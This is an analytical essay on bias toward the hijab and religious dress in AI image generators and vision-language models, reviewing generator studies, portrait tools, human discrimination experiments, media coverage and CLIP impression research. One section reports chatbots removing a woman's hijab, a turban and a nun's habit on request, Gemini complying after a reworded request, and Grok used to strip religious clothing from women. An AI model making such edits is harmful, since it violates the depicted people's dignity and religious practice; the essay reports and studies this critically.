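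The sports pictures avoid most of that problem, because people rarely exercise in formal robes. Clothing was impractical in 15.9% of them (18.2% for Gemini, the newer generator, and 13.6% for DALL-E 3). In these cases, the generators seem to have matched the clothing to the country in the prompt rather than the activity. Labelling clothing as impractical still requires judgement. The label also covers business suits, and a headscarf isn't necessarily impractical for football, whose rules have allowed players to wear one since 2014.

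One picture per combination is enough to compare regions, because each contains many countries, but a single country's result could be due to chance. To check this, Alsudais generated ten more football pictures for one country whose earlier pictures had both labels, and nine of the ten had both labels again.

### What prompt rewriting adds

OpenAI's system expands a short prompt into a longer one before passing it to DALL-E 3, and this step can add clothing that the user didn't mention. When a prompt asked for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking a meal, the expanded version described a Middle Eastern couple and added that they were "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire" and preparing "a traditional Saudi dish".

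Alsudais found the word "traditional" in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts behind pictures with traditional clothing and in 16.6% of the others. That looks like strong evidence against the rewriting, but the word is much more common for some activities than for others:

| Activity | Pictures with traditional clothing, both generators | Rewritten prompts containing "traditional", DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
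| Cooking at home | 44.7% | 88.5% |
| Drinking coffee | 42.5% | 31.5% |
| Playing football | 23.3% | 4.3% |
| Jogging | 19.4% | 10.1% |
| Working from home | 12.1% | 1.0% |

Cooking prompts nearly always contain the word, often perhaps because of the food, and cooking pictures also show the most traditional clothing. Even if the word had no connection with clothing within any one activity, the mix of activities would lead it to appear in about 39% of the prompts for pictures with traditional clothing and 22% of the rest. This estimate assumes that DALL-E 3's pictures are spread across activities in the same way as both generators' pictures combined. The mix of activities could therefore account for about half of the gap.

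The football pictures also suggest that prompt rewriting is only part of the cause. Nearly a quarter of the pictures show traditional clothing, though the word "traditional" is rare in their prompts. Other wording can have the same effect, however. One rewritten prompt specified players dressed for the sport "while also reflecting their cultural context", and the resulting picture got both labels.

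The effect of the rewriting would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could take the rewritten prompts that mention clothing, delete only the clothing words, and send both versions to a generator that does not rewrite prompts. Comparing the images would show how much the added words matter.

Automatic scoring is a third source of pressure. Developers often use models such as CLIP to check how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN and the chat model GPT-4.1 mini all gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional clothing, although no prompt had asked for it. The difference was small for CLIP, at 33.5 against 32.8 out of 100. When Alsudais removed the country's name from the prompt, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave higher scores to the pictures without traditional clothing, while CLIP still gave slightly higher scores to those with it.

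The two sets of pictures show different countries, so the countries' names or the scenery may explain some of the difference. Scoring two pictures of people from the same country, one with traditional clothes and one without, would isolate the effect of the clothing. If the preference remained, developers who kept only the best-scoring pictures would be selecting for traditional dress. Filtering training data with CLIP scores, as was done for LAION-400M, could have the same effect.

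Alsudais calls the overall pattern "AI Orientalism", which includes image generators' tendency to use traditional clothes and similar cues as a shortcut for nationality. The name comes from Orientalism, Edward Said's term for a Western tradition of portraying "the East" as exotic, backward and unlike the West. Scholars disagree about how far Orientalism explains such tendencies, but the rates do not depend on the explanation.

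### Counting "cultural symbols" in pictures of women

In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, Zhao and Liu (2025) try to measure Orientalism as Said described it. They combined 12 countries with 11 subjects, such as "women", "festivals" and "cities", to make prompts like "women in China", and used GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Nano Banana to generate 396 pictures. They classed the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Australia as Western and the other seven countries, including Brazil and Russia, as Eastern.

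Four vision-language models coded the pictures: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each counted the political symbols, such as flags and parliaments, and the cultural symbols, such as traditional clothes, temples and lanterns. It also rated how modern the picture looked, from 1 for fully traditional to 5 for fully modern. These are the averages for pictures of women and men:

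| Subject | Cultural symbols, Eastern | Cultural symbols, Western | Modernity, Eastern | Modernity, Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.40 | 3.12 |
| Men | 2.52 | 2.37 | 2.79 | 3.13 |

Images of Eastern people contain more cultural symbols than images of Western people, but almost all of the difference is among women. This fits the idea that generators use women's appearance to show where a picture is set.

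Zhao and Liu overstate how certain this is. Their paper contains only 36 pictures of "women", 21 Eastern and 15 Western, and as many of "men". Yet the test comparing women and men has 264 observations, and an appendix gives 84 Eastern and 60 Western images for each subject. The appendix's numbers are exactly four times too large, which suggests that Zhao and Liu counted each picture four times, once for each model that coded it. Another table gives a smaller gap in cultural symbols, 3.67 against 2.54, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. The gap in modernity is better supported. Its p-value would be about 0.03 with 36 pictures and the effect size that Zhao and Liu report.

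Two human experts checked the 67 of 396 pictures on which the four models disagreed most. Their agreement with the models was good, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Choosing pictures this way is a sensible way to find difficult cases, but it can't reveal a mistake that all four models share. If every model labels a woman in a headscarf and jeans as traditional, the experts won't check that picture.

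The models count each visible instance of a symbol separately, so five women in traditional dress add five symbols while one woman adds one. A generator that draws Eastern women in groups and Western women alone would produce a gap even if every woman dressed in the style of her country.

The study doesn't count headscarves separately, and Egypt is its only Middle Eastern country. It has three pictures of "women in Egypt", one from each generator. That is too few to draw any conclusion about the hijab, but the gap between Eastern and Western women is a good reason to collect more.

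### Whether the divide follows the English language

Zhao and Liu argue that the old line between West and East has moved, and that generators now depict only the United States and the United Kingdom as modern political nations and make everyone else look exotic, including the French and the Germans. They call this "English-language centrism" and attribute it to English training data and the concentration of AI companies in the United States.

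They base this on an index that subtracts a score for "cultural exoticization" from a score for political sovereignty. The United States scores +0.17 and the United Kingdom +0.02. France and Germany score −0.44 and −0.49, close to South Korea at −0.48, and Egypt has the lowest score at −0.64.

This index depends heavily on flags. A flag raises the political score, and its absence raises the exotic one. These two effects account for about half the gap between the United States and Germany. Flags also count as political symbols and as signs of sovereignty. The rules for landmarks may add to the difference between Britain and France, because Big Ben counts as political while the Eiffel Tower counts as cultural.

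The count of cultural symbols includes clothing, and the English-language divide mostly disappears there. The United States (1.92) and Australia (2.00) have the fewest symbols, but the United Kingdom (3.17) falls between Brazil (3.08) and South Korea (3.43). Australia is also a problem for the claim, since it is English-speaking but has a negative index.

Zhao and Liu noticed the divide in their results and then tested it on the same results. Comparing the two highest of twelve countries with the other ten will always show a gap, so the very small p-value they report means little. Testing the idea properly requires a new set of countries and prompts in several languages. For now, the divide is better supported for flags than for headscarves.

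### Portrait tools that replace the hijab with hair

Removing or leaving out a group's visible marks is called erasure. The broadest test of it for the hijab comes from Moazzam (2026), a legal scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases*, a letter to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, Moazzam describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid tools that make professional portraits. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with generated hair. The other three gave inconsistent results and sometimes kept a distorted or partial covering. None offered a way to keep the hijab.

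A profile from her law school, *AI Headshot Apps Removed Her Hijab*, gives a slightly different account. In it, she tested more than 25 tools with selfies, all of them removed the hijab, and two gave mixed results. She worked on the test for about a year and tried the tools again some months later. Some tools prompted her to choose whether to keep accessories such as glasses, but none did so for the hijab.

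Either version shows that the problem is widespread. If the 25 tools were a random sample of all such products, 22 failures would put the true failure rate between 69% and 97%, with 95% confidence. But several of the tools may run on the same generator and share its faults, which would make the number of independent tests much smaller. Neither account names the tools or says how many photographs each one received. If most of the pictures were selfies of one woman, the results may also depend on her face or how she ties her scarf.

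Moazzam suggests that women in hijabs are missing or rare in the training data. The tools' design could be another cause. Many portrait tools extract facial features from the uploaded photograph and generate a new picture around them from a description such as "professional headshot", rather than retouching the original. If the extracted features don't include the scarf, the generator has to fill in the top of the head, and it will usually draw hair.

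On this account the tools would also remove a woolly hat, which one could test by uploading photos of the same woman in a hijab, in a woolly hat and with a shaved head. If the tools gave her long hair every time, they would be drawing a typical portrait regardless of her headwear or hair. If they kept the hat and removed the hijab, the cause would have to be something about the hijab.

There is some evidence that image tools remove unusual features in general. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) describes a woman whose rare skin condition was missing from her edited workplace photograph. Tests by BBC Wales found that several AI tools removed visible differences from people's pictures. This makes hostility to Islam a less likely explanation for the missing hijabs, though the result is no more acceptable to a woman who covers her hair for religious reasons.

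### Chatbots that remove a hijab on request

In other cases the user asks for the removal. On 1 October 2026, the Guardian published a test in which its reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from a woman in an AI-generated picture. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), a post by Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, prompted the test. He had shared a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to show her without her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It is unclear which software produced the altered image.

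SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes how the newspaper extended the test to other garments. A dash means that account gives no result for the combination.

| Request | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a woman's hijab | Did so | Did so | Refused, then did so when asked to make her look more "western" |
| Remove a Sikh man's turban | Did so | – | Did so after a change of wording |
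| Remove a nun's habit | Did so | – | Did so |
| Remove a woman's dress | Refused | Refused | – |

The fourth chatbot, Claude, can't edit pictures, and it answered that it wouldn't remove someone's hijab even if it could. The four companies declined to comment.

A test like this shows that something can happen, but not how often. A chatbot that complied with only 5% of such requests could still comply in a single test. Repeating the test gives a better idea of the rate. Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women’s images, Guardian finds* (2026) reports that the newspaper ran its own tests and that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all removed a hijab from an AI-generated picture. If each newspaper made one attempt per chatbot, a chatbot that complies less than about a fifth of the time would be unlikely to comply both times.

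The results show what ChatGPT and Grok treat as undressing a person. They don't show that the chatbots treat Muslims worse than others, since ChatGPT and Gemini also removed the turban and the habit. ChatGPT said that removing a hijab changes a head covering, whereas removing a dress would expose the body. Chatbots may invent explanations of their own behaviour after the fact, but this one fits what ChatGPT and Grok did. ChatGPT acknowledged only later in the conversation that uncovering a woman's hair can violate her privacy or religious practice.

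Comparing the hijab with a dress reveals that rule, but not whether the chatbots recognise the hijab as religious. Comparing it with a baseball cap would help test this. If a chatbot removes both without comment, it is treating the hijab as an ordinary accessory. If it hesitates only over the hijab, it distinguishes between the two, even if it then complies.

Gemini's response to the word "western" comes closest in the test to showing a learned association, because the new request didn't mention the hijab. Gemini may have linked a Western appearance with uncovered hair, even though millions of women in Europe and North America wear a hijab. But the request followed one to remove the hijab, and Gemini may have treated it as a rewording of that request. Asking for a more "western" look in a new conversation, preferably many times and with pictures of several women, would show which explanation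 is right.

### Pictures that people chose to make

People had already used an image tool this way on pictures of real women. *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (Tenbarge, WIRED, January 2026) describes a review of 500 Grok-generated images. In about 5% of them, a user had made Grok remove religious or cultural clothing from a woman or add it to her. The garments included hijabs, saris and nuns' habits. Users chose the garments in these cases, and the failure was that Grok carried out their requests.

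The same is true of a larger collection from India. *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) covers 1,326 AI-generated images and videos from 297 accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers picked accounts that regularly posted hateful content, so the collection can't show how common such pictures are there. Sexualised pictures of Muslim women drew the most engagement, with 6.7 million interactions, a total that must include views. Other pictures showed Muslims as snakes, using skullcaps to identify them as Muslim.

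Those pictures are evidence of misuse, but they can't show that a generator itself associates the hijab with sex or the skullcap with danger, because a person decided what to ask for and which results to post. To find a learned association, a researcher would also need the prompts, and would look for cases where the user asked only for "a Muslim woman" and the generator added sexual content.

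## How people and the media treat religious dress

A vision-language model learns from pictures people took and words people wrote, so its associations with a headscarf could come from those people. In experiments, annotators saw a hijab as a striking difference between women, and German employers were far less likely to call back an applicant who wore one. The evidence on the media is more mixed. Researchers who study news coverage find a focus on terrorism and violations of women's rights, but many memes and GIFs support the hijab.

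### What makes a person look different

In *Generalized People Diversity* (2024), Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues at Google asked annotators which differences between people stand out, because they wanted image searches to return a wider variety of people. They hired eight annotators, two each from Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines. Each annotator saw sets of three photographs and picked the person most different from the other two. Each set received four votes, one from each country.

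Twelve of the sets showed one person in a hijab and two people in Western clothes, and annotators from all four countries consistently picked the person in the hijab. This was to be expected, since only one of the three people wore a headscarf, so the team used two new sets to compare the hijab with skin tone. Each contained two women with the same skin tone, one of them in a hijab, and a bareheaded woman with a different skin tone. The woman in the hijab got three of the four votes in one set and all four in the other.

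Seven votes out of eight are unlikely to be chance, but they concern only six photographs, and the women may have differed in other ways. The team used 100 sets for a similar comparison between gender and skin tone, and the person of a different gender was the usual choice in 81 of them. They write that attire such as the hijab has "an even greater impact", but they describe no set that compares a hijab with a difference in gender.

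The result may also depend on where the annotators live. Muslims are a minority in all four countries, and annotators in a place where most women cover their hair might have seen the bareheaded women as unusual instead. Annotators can also call a woman different without calling her dangerous or oppressed.

Srinivasan and colleagues also checked whether rankings from CoCa, an image-text model related to CLIP, matched the annotators' choices. In both sets, CoCa's embeddings ranked the woman with the different skin tone as adding the most variety. The hijab came first only after the team isolated the part of the embedding that describes people and adjusted it using judgements of about 30,000 sets of photographs. Training on captioned pictures alone had not produced this human priority, at least in these two cases. CoCa's original embeddings also respond to backgrounds, which may have affected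 its ranking.

### Job applications with and without a headscarf

German job applications usually include a photograph, so researchers can use them to test how employers react to a headscarf. In *Discrimination against Female Migrants Wearing Headscarves*, Weichselbaumer (2016) answered job advertisements as three invented women with identical qualifications. One had a German name, Sandra Bauer. The other two had the Turkish name Meryem Öztürk, but only one wore a headscarf in her photograph.

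The same woman posed for all the pictures, and Weichselbaumer chose her because she could pass as either German or Turkish. Representatives of Berlin's Turkish community helped select the photographs. The scarf had a modern style that left the throat uncovered, to suggest that the applicant wasn't especially strict about religion. This choice should have kept discrimination to a minimum.

Weichselbaumer sent almost 1,500 applications for office jobs over a year, according to *Study* (2016), DW's news report on the experiment. The first two call-back rates below come from a summary by IZA, which published the paper, and the third comes from DW.

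| Name | Photograph | Call-back rate | Applications per call-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandra Bauer | No headscarf | 18.8% | 5 |
| Meryem Öztürk | No headscarf | 13.5% | 7 |
| Meryem Öztürk | Headscarf | 4.2% | 24 |

The Turkish name lowered the rate by 5.3 percentage points, and the headscarf lowered it by another 9.3. If each woman sent about 500 applications, the margin of error on the headscarf's effect is about 3.5 points, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

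Employers could already guess from the name that the applicant had a Turkish background, so the headscarf must have mattered as more than a sign of Turkish origin. It could still have signalled religion, because a Turkish name doesn't show whether someone is a practising Muslim. Weichselbaumer draws on social identity theory, which holds that people gain self-esteem by valuing their own group above others. On this view, employers see a woman in a headscarf as more strongly attached to an outside group and therefore as more distant. The experiment didn't include a Sandra Bauer in a headscarf, so it can't show whether the scarf has the same effect without the Turkish name.

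Surveys also suggest that more people object to headscarves than to Muslims. Weichselbaumer cites a 2014 study of six European countries by Marc Helbling, in which about a quarter of respondents opposed Muslims, while nearly 60% disagreed with women wearing headscarves. Some objectors may have seen the headscarf as a sign of fundamentalism or of women's oppression, and others as a refusal to integrate. A low call-back rate can't show which of these judgements an employer made.

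A later project tested hiring in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom between 2016 and 2018. *The “Big Two” in Hiring Discrimination* explains that each employer received only one invented application. This makes employers less likely to become suspicious, but it also means that researchers can't compare how the same employer responds to different applicants. In *Discrimination Unveiled* (2023), Mariña Fernández-Reino, Valentina Di Stasio and Susanne Veit analysed the applications from Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. They found strong discrimination against women with headscarves in Germany and the Netherlands, especially in jobs with customer contact, and much less in Spain.

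### Reactions face to face

Employers in the United States seldom receive photographs with job applications, so researchers there have sent women to apply in person. Weichselbaumer describes two such experiments. One, reported by Ghumman and Ryan in 2013, involved 112 visits to shops in two Midwestern malls. Staff were equally likely to tell women with and without headscarves about job openings, but less likely to let those in headscarves complete an application or to call them back.

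In the other experiment, King and Ahmad (2010) analysed 81 visits around Washington. Managers called back 24% of the women in Muslim dress and 35% of the others. With about 40 visits in each group, the margin of error on this 11-point gap is around 20 points, so the experiment was too small to show whether the difference is real. Conversations were shorter when the women wore Muslim dress, and the women reported more negative treatment. The Muslim dress was a black robe and a black hijab, so the results don't isolate the effect of the headscarf. The women also knew what they were wearing and may have behaved differently because of it.

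*Responses to the Islamic headscarf in everyday interactions*, a field experiment in the metros of Brussels, Paris and Vienna, found that reactions to the headscarf depended on sex and place. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in the Paris metro with a woman who wore a recognisably Romani skirt. Female passengers stood closer to her than when she wore other clothes, although many Europeans are prejudiced against Roma people. The passengers may have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced, so polite behaviour is not proof that a stereotype is absent.

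Most of this behaviour could never reach a model directly. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her headscarf doesn't publish her photograph with a hostile caption. The experiments show that some people treat the headscarf as a reason to reject a woman, but a model could learn this attitude only from published words and pictures that reflect it.

### The turban effect

In the experiment most closely connected to the word "terrorist", Unkelbach and colleagues (2008) asked players of a computer game to decide quickly whether to shoot people who appeared on the screen. According to Weichselbaumer's summary, players shot more at people who wore a turban or a hijab, which the researchers called the turban effect.

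In games of this kind, some of the people hold a gun and others hold something harmless, and the player should shoot only those with a gun. Shooting more often can therefore produce more correct answers as well as more mistakes. Researchers separate a player's ability to recognise a gun from the player's readiness to shoot by calculating

ability = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where H is the share of armed people the player shoots, F is the share of unarmed people the player shoots, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A lower threshold means a greater readiness to shoot. These invented figures show what a turban effect could look like:

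| Person on screen | Armed people shot | Unarmed people shot | Ability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bareheaded | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Turban or hijab | 94% | 16% | 2.55 | −0.28 |

The player recognises guns equally well in both rows but needs less evidence to shoot someone with covered hair. This matters most for unarmed people with covered hair, whose risk of being shot is 60% higher.

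The name "turban effect" covers both turbans and headscarves, which may produce different reactions. In another experiment that Weichselbaumer describes, Ghumman and Jackson (2008) showed American students the applications and photographs of people with different religious markers. The students rated men in turbans the least employable and women in headscarves the most. The students may have been more liberal than most managers, and they didn't have to work with anyone they chose. But the contrast fits the audits of CLIP, in which the link with "terrorist" was stronger for Middle Eastern men than for women.

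Both experiments used the turban as a sign of Islam. Many men who wear turbans in Western countries are Sikhs, so a reaction against people assumed to be Muslim may often affect Sikhs instead.

### What newspapers choose to cover

News photographs come with captions, so they are a more plausible way for human attitudes to shape a model's associations. Rochelle Terman's *Islamophobia and Media Portrayals of Muslim Women* (2017) analyses 35 years of coverage of women abroad in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Terman used a structural topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. It can also test whether a topic is more common in articles about certain countries.

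Terman found that the newspapers were more likely to report on women in Muslim and Middle Eastern countries if those countries violated women's rights. Elsewhere, they were more likely to report on women if the country respected women's rights. Articles about Muslim women also emphasised inequality and abuse, even in countries with relatively good records on women's rights.

This kind of selection can mislead readers even if every article is accurate. Suppose two countries each produce 100 possible stories about women in a year, 10 of them about abuses. A newspaper prints 20 stories from each country, including 8 about abuses in the first and 2 about abuses in the second. Abuses make up 40% of the coverage of the first country and 10% of the coverage of the second, though both countries have the same record. A model trained on the articles would learn a link between women and abuse that is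 four times as strong for the first country as for the second.

*Unveiling the Veil* (Ibrahim and Fahmy, 2025) reviews earlier research on the media and identifies three recurring stereotypes of Muslim women: the oppressed victim, the exotic woman and the radical or terrorist. One study it cites found that 36% of British news stories about Muslims were about terrorism. That figure covers Muslims in general, so it doesn't measure how often the stories linked women in headscarves to terrorism.

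It is also unclear how closely newspaper coverage resembles the data models learn from. Girrbach and colleagues measured the tone of LAION-400M captions with VADER, a program that scores text mainly by looking up positive and negative words. After they left out neutral captions, 40% of those on images of people perceived as Middle Eastern were negative, the highest share of any group. But only 21% of captions on images of women were negative, compared with 33% for men. The study doesn't give a separate figure for Middle Eastern women, which could differ from both the 40% and the 21%.

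The newspapers' focus on women's rights may also be weaker in LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues condensed the 20 topics most strongly associated with each group into a few keywords. "Women's rights" appears for women perceived as Latino but not for women perceived as Middle Eastern, whose keywords include "Islam", "data protection" and "archeology". But the topics come from machine-written descriptions, which would miss a mention of oppression in the original caption, so a fair comparison with Terman's results would need the original captions.

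### Memes and GIFs that support the hijab

Ibrahim and Fahmy collected 500 memes and 500 GIFs that people had uploaded after the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. They searched for "hijab" on two meme websites and on Giphy, a large collection of GIFs, and took the newest results.

Two researchers from the Middle East, one of whom wears a hijab, coded the material. They recorded the type of covering, whether a hijab looked modern or traditional, the woman's emotion and activity, and whether she looked at the viewer. They also recorded the camera angle and shot distance, and judged whether the words and picture together supported or opposed the hijab. Their agreement on that last judgement was 0.85 out of 1.

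| | Memes | GIFs |
|---|---|---|
| Support the hijab | 47.4% | 70.0% |
| Oppose the hijab | 41.6% | 9.8% |
| Show a modern, colourful hijab | 58.6% | 88.0% |
| Show a traditional black hijab | 20.0% | 9.6% |
| Have a humorous or sarcastic tone | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Contain text | 97.4% | 45.0% |

Of the GIFs in the sample, 58.7% supported the hijab and 25.7% opposed it. The women shown often smiled, played sports or protested, and none carried a weapon. These findings go against the idea that online pictures of the hijab are mainly hostile. They also suggest that a model trained on such GIFs could learn to connect a headscarf with happiness or sport.

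Ibrahim and Fahmy say that all the visuals they analysed challenge the usual stereotypes, which is inconsistent with their finding that more than two-fifths of the memes opposed the hijab. They treat features such as eye contact, close-ups and a level camera as evidence against the stereotypes of the victim and the terrorist, but a meme can combine a friendly close-up with an insult. They don't report how many memes portrayed women as oppressed and how many as terrorists, the figures most needed for a comparison with models.

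CLIP also responds to words printed in a picture, so it could learn a hostile association from a sarcastic meme whose author meant to mock that association. Whether it does would depend on how often the same words appear with headscarves elsewhere.

The timing probably made the sample more sympathetic than usual. New Zealand's prime minister and several television presenters had worn headscarves in solidarity with the victims, and Ibrahim and Fahmy acknowledge that this may have influenced what people posted. They didn't code news pictures from the same weeks, so their contrast with traditional media relies on older studies that used different methods.

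### Whether CLIP learns the impressions that people share

If models absorb attitudes from what people publish, they should learn common attitudes more readily than rare ones. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 43 CLIP models and 1,004 computer-generated faces. In an earlier study, at least 30 people had rated each face on 34 attributes, including age, happiness and trustworthiness.

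For each attribute, the researchers wrote two opposing descriptions. A face's score for trustworthiness, for example, was its cosine similarity to "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" minus its similarity to the same phrase with "devious" in place of "trustworthy". They then compared each model's ranking of the faces with people's ranking, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

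The models tended to match human raters best on the attributes that raters agreed about most. The correlation between raters' agreement and the models' match with their ratings was between 0.72 and 0.76 in the three families of models. However, the models matched raters less well on who looked Black or White than the raters' strong agreement would predict.

Part of the correlation may come from the way the test works. If raters disagree, their average rating contains a lot of chance variation, which no model could reproduce. Even a perfect model's correlation is limited to roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability, the share of the variation that would reappear with new raters. The limit is 0.9 for a reliability of 0.81 and 0.5 for a reliability of 0.25. People also tend to agree about things they can see, such as a smile, and those are easier for a model to learn anyway. The result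 therefore doesn't prove that models learn an impression because many people share it.

A comparison of models trained on different amounts of data avoids the first problem, because the human ratings stay the same. These are the average matches with human rankings for models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs:

| Attribute | 80 million | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
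| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Godly | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Wolfe and colleagues found that models trained on even the smallest dataset could recognise happiness, but only those trained on the largest judged the trustworthiness of faces much as people do. A face doesn't show whether a person is honest, so the models trained on the largest dataset had learned a human prejudice more faithfully. This is consistent with the earlier comparison of 131 CLIP models, in which dataset size had no significant effect on bias, because that comparison measured how strongly a model preferred one group to another, while Wolfe and colleagues measured how closely a model's impressions matched people's.

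None of the 34 attributes concerns religious dress. "Godly" is the only one about religious character, and the match with people's ratings was weak at every size. The raters were also from the US, most of them White, and might judge a woman in a headscarf differently from how people in Cairo or Jakarta would. To apply the same method to the hijab, researchers could ask people in several countries to rate portraits of the same women with and without a scarf. They could then check whether the change in CLIP's scores matches one country's judgements more closely than another's.

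Such portraits would need matching expressions, because *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that CLIP, like humans, judges people more positively when they smile more. If the women smiled less in the pictures with scarves, the scarf would seem to make CLIP's judgement more negative even if it had no effect.

### Tracing an association to its source

No study has yet traced a particular model's association with the hijab to a particular body of text or pictures. Newspapers, memes and CLIP could all link headscarves with oppression without CLIP having learned the link from newspapers or memes. Counting how often captions mention headscarves and a given topic together might not reveal the source either. Girrbach and colleagues point out that bias can spread through words that often occur together. If captions on pictures of headscarves often name a certain country,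 and captions that name the country often mention attacks, a model might connect headscarves with attacks even if few captions mention both.

Girrbach and colleagues have released machine-written descriptions of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, and many mention clothing. For a first attempt, a researcher could search these descriptions for women in headscarves, then count the words in the original captions and group the captions by website. The search results would need checking by hand, because one of the published examples uses "headscarf" for the white headcloth of a man at a podium in Dubai.

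The count would show where hostile pairings are most common, but not that a model learned from them. To test that, researchers would have to train one CLIP model on the full collection and another without the captioned headscarf pictures from, say, news websites. A third model, trained with the same number of headscarf pictures removed at random, would show whether any change came from losing the news pictures in particular or just from having fewer headscarf pictures.

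## When an inference from religious dress is a stereotype

Imagine a photograph of a woman in a black headscarf waiting at a bus stop. A vision-language model could make any of these statements about her:

- She wears a hijab.
- She is probably Muslim.
- She is from the Middle East.
- She is devout.
- She is oppressed.
- She is a terrorist.

Most people would accept a model mentioning a woman's hijab but not saying that she is a terrorist. Statements between these extremes are harder to judge. It helps to ask whether a viewer can see what the statement describes, whether it is probable, whether it allows for differences among women who wear the hijab, and whether the task needs it.

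| Statement | Visible? | Probable? | Allows for differences among wearers? | Needed for a task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wears a hijab | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Often |
| She is probably Muslim | No | In most places | Yes | Sometimes |
| She is from the Middle East | No | No, only more probable than for other women | No | Rarely |
| She is devout | No | Depends on the place | No | Rarely |
| She is oppressed | No | Depends on the place, her family and the meaning of the word | No | Rarely |
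| She is a terrorist | No | No | No | No |

Even "she wears a hijab" involves some interpretation. A viewer sees cloth covering a woman's head, and a woman who lost her hair during chemotherapy could wear the same cloth. "Headscarf" is less likely to be wrong, though "hijab" is more informative if it is right.

The tests differ most on "she is probably Muslim". Religion can't be seen, but the guess will usually be correct, and "probably" marks it as a guess. "She is from the Middle East" is a worse guess, because most Muslims live elsewhere, including more than 200 million in Indonesia.

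A headscarf is stronger evidence of devotion where women are free to leave it off. A woman who covers her hair in a city where few others do may well be devout, but in Iran, where the law requires a headscarf, wearing one is weak evidence of faith.

"Oppressed" describes how other people treat a woman, which a picture of her in a headscarf at a bus stop doesn't show. If the input shows that the bus stop is in Tehran, the model can correctly say that the law requires women there to cover their hair, but the law doesn't show what she thinks of the scarf.

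A statement can also describe something visible, be probably true, and allow for differences among wearers, yet still be irrelevant to the task. For example, hiring software may correctly detect a hijab, but there is no good reason to use that in a candidate's score.

### A raised probability can still be tiny

"More probable than for others" and "probable" are easy to confuse, and the difference is largest for rare traits. In an invented population of 100 million women, 5 million wear a hijab:

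| Trait | Women in a hijab who have it | Other women who have it | Times as likely with a hijab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 4,750,000 (95%) | 4,750,000 (5%) | 19 |
| From the Middle East | 1,250,000 (25%) | 1,900,000 (2%) | 12.5 |
| Devout | 3,000,000 (60%) | 28,500,000 (30%) | 2 |
| Terrorist | 10 (0.0002%) | 19 (0.00002%) | 10 |

The tenfold ratio for "terrorist" is an assumption chosen to favor the stereotype, not an estimate. Even with that ratio, a model that applied the label to every woman in a hijab would be wrong about 4,999,990 of them and would miss 19 of the 29 terrorists.

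"Devout" is true of most women in a hijab here, but a model that applied the word to all of them would mislabel 2 million.

A word with a high ratio gets a high contrastive score from CLIP, even if the word is rare. If captions matched this table, "terrorist" would score higher than "devout" for a woman in a hijab, although "devout" describes 300,000 times as many of these women.

### Whether stereotypes can be accurate

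Lee Jussim, a social psychologist at Rutgers University, argues that many stereotypes are fairly accurate. He defines a stereotype as any belief about a group's attributes. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he points out that such beliefs can't all be false, because then it would be wrong to believe that two groups differ and also wrong to believe that they don't.

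Jussim's evidence comes from more than 50 studies that compare people's beliefs with facts. A researcher might ask 30 students to estimate the college graduation rates of five demographic groups, then correlate their average estimates with census figures. Nearly all the correlations based on average estimates are above 0.50, as are about half of those based on one person's estimates. Fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology are that large. Jussim adds that people use these beliefs fairly sensibly, relying on them when they know little about a person and mostly dropping them when they have clear and relevant information.

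In a post for SPSP, Jussim (2018) accepts that some stereotypes are inaccurate. He writes, for example, that beliefs about national character often don't match personality tests and that beliefs about political groups exaggerate real differences. He also thinks almost any claim about "all" members of a group is false.

A high correlation doesn't show that people's estimates are close to the truth, either. Suppose the true rates of terrorism in three groups are 1, 2 and 3 per million, and people guess 1%, 2% and 3%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every guess is 10,000 times too high. Researchers can detect this error by also measuring how far the guesses are from the true rates, which matters far more than the correlation for rare, frightening traits.

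Jussim's argument therefore gives some support to "she is probably Muslim" but none to "she is a terrorist". It also concerns the numerical estimates people give researchers. Captions are a different kind of evidence, because people write them about events that seemed worth publishing.

The psychologists Bian and Cimpian object that Jussim's studies measure the wrong kind of belief. "Fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is a statistical belief. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is a generic one, because it concerns mosquitoes as a kind and mentions no quantity. People accept the generic belief even though few mosquitoes have the virus, but they reject "books are paperbacks" even though most books are.

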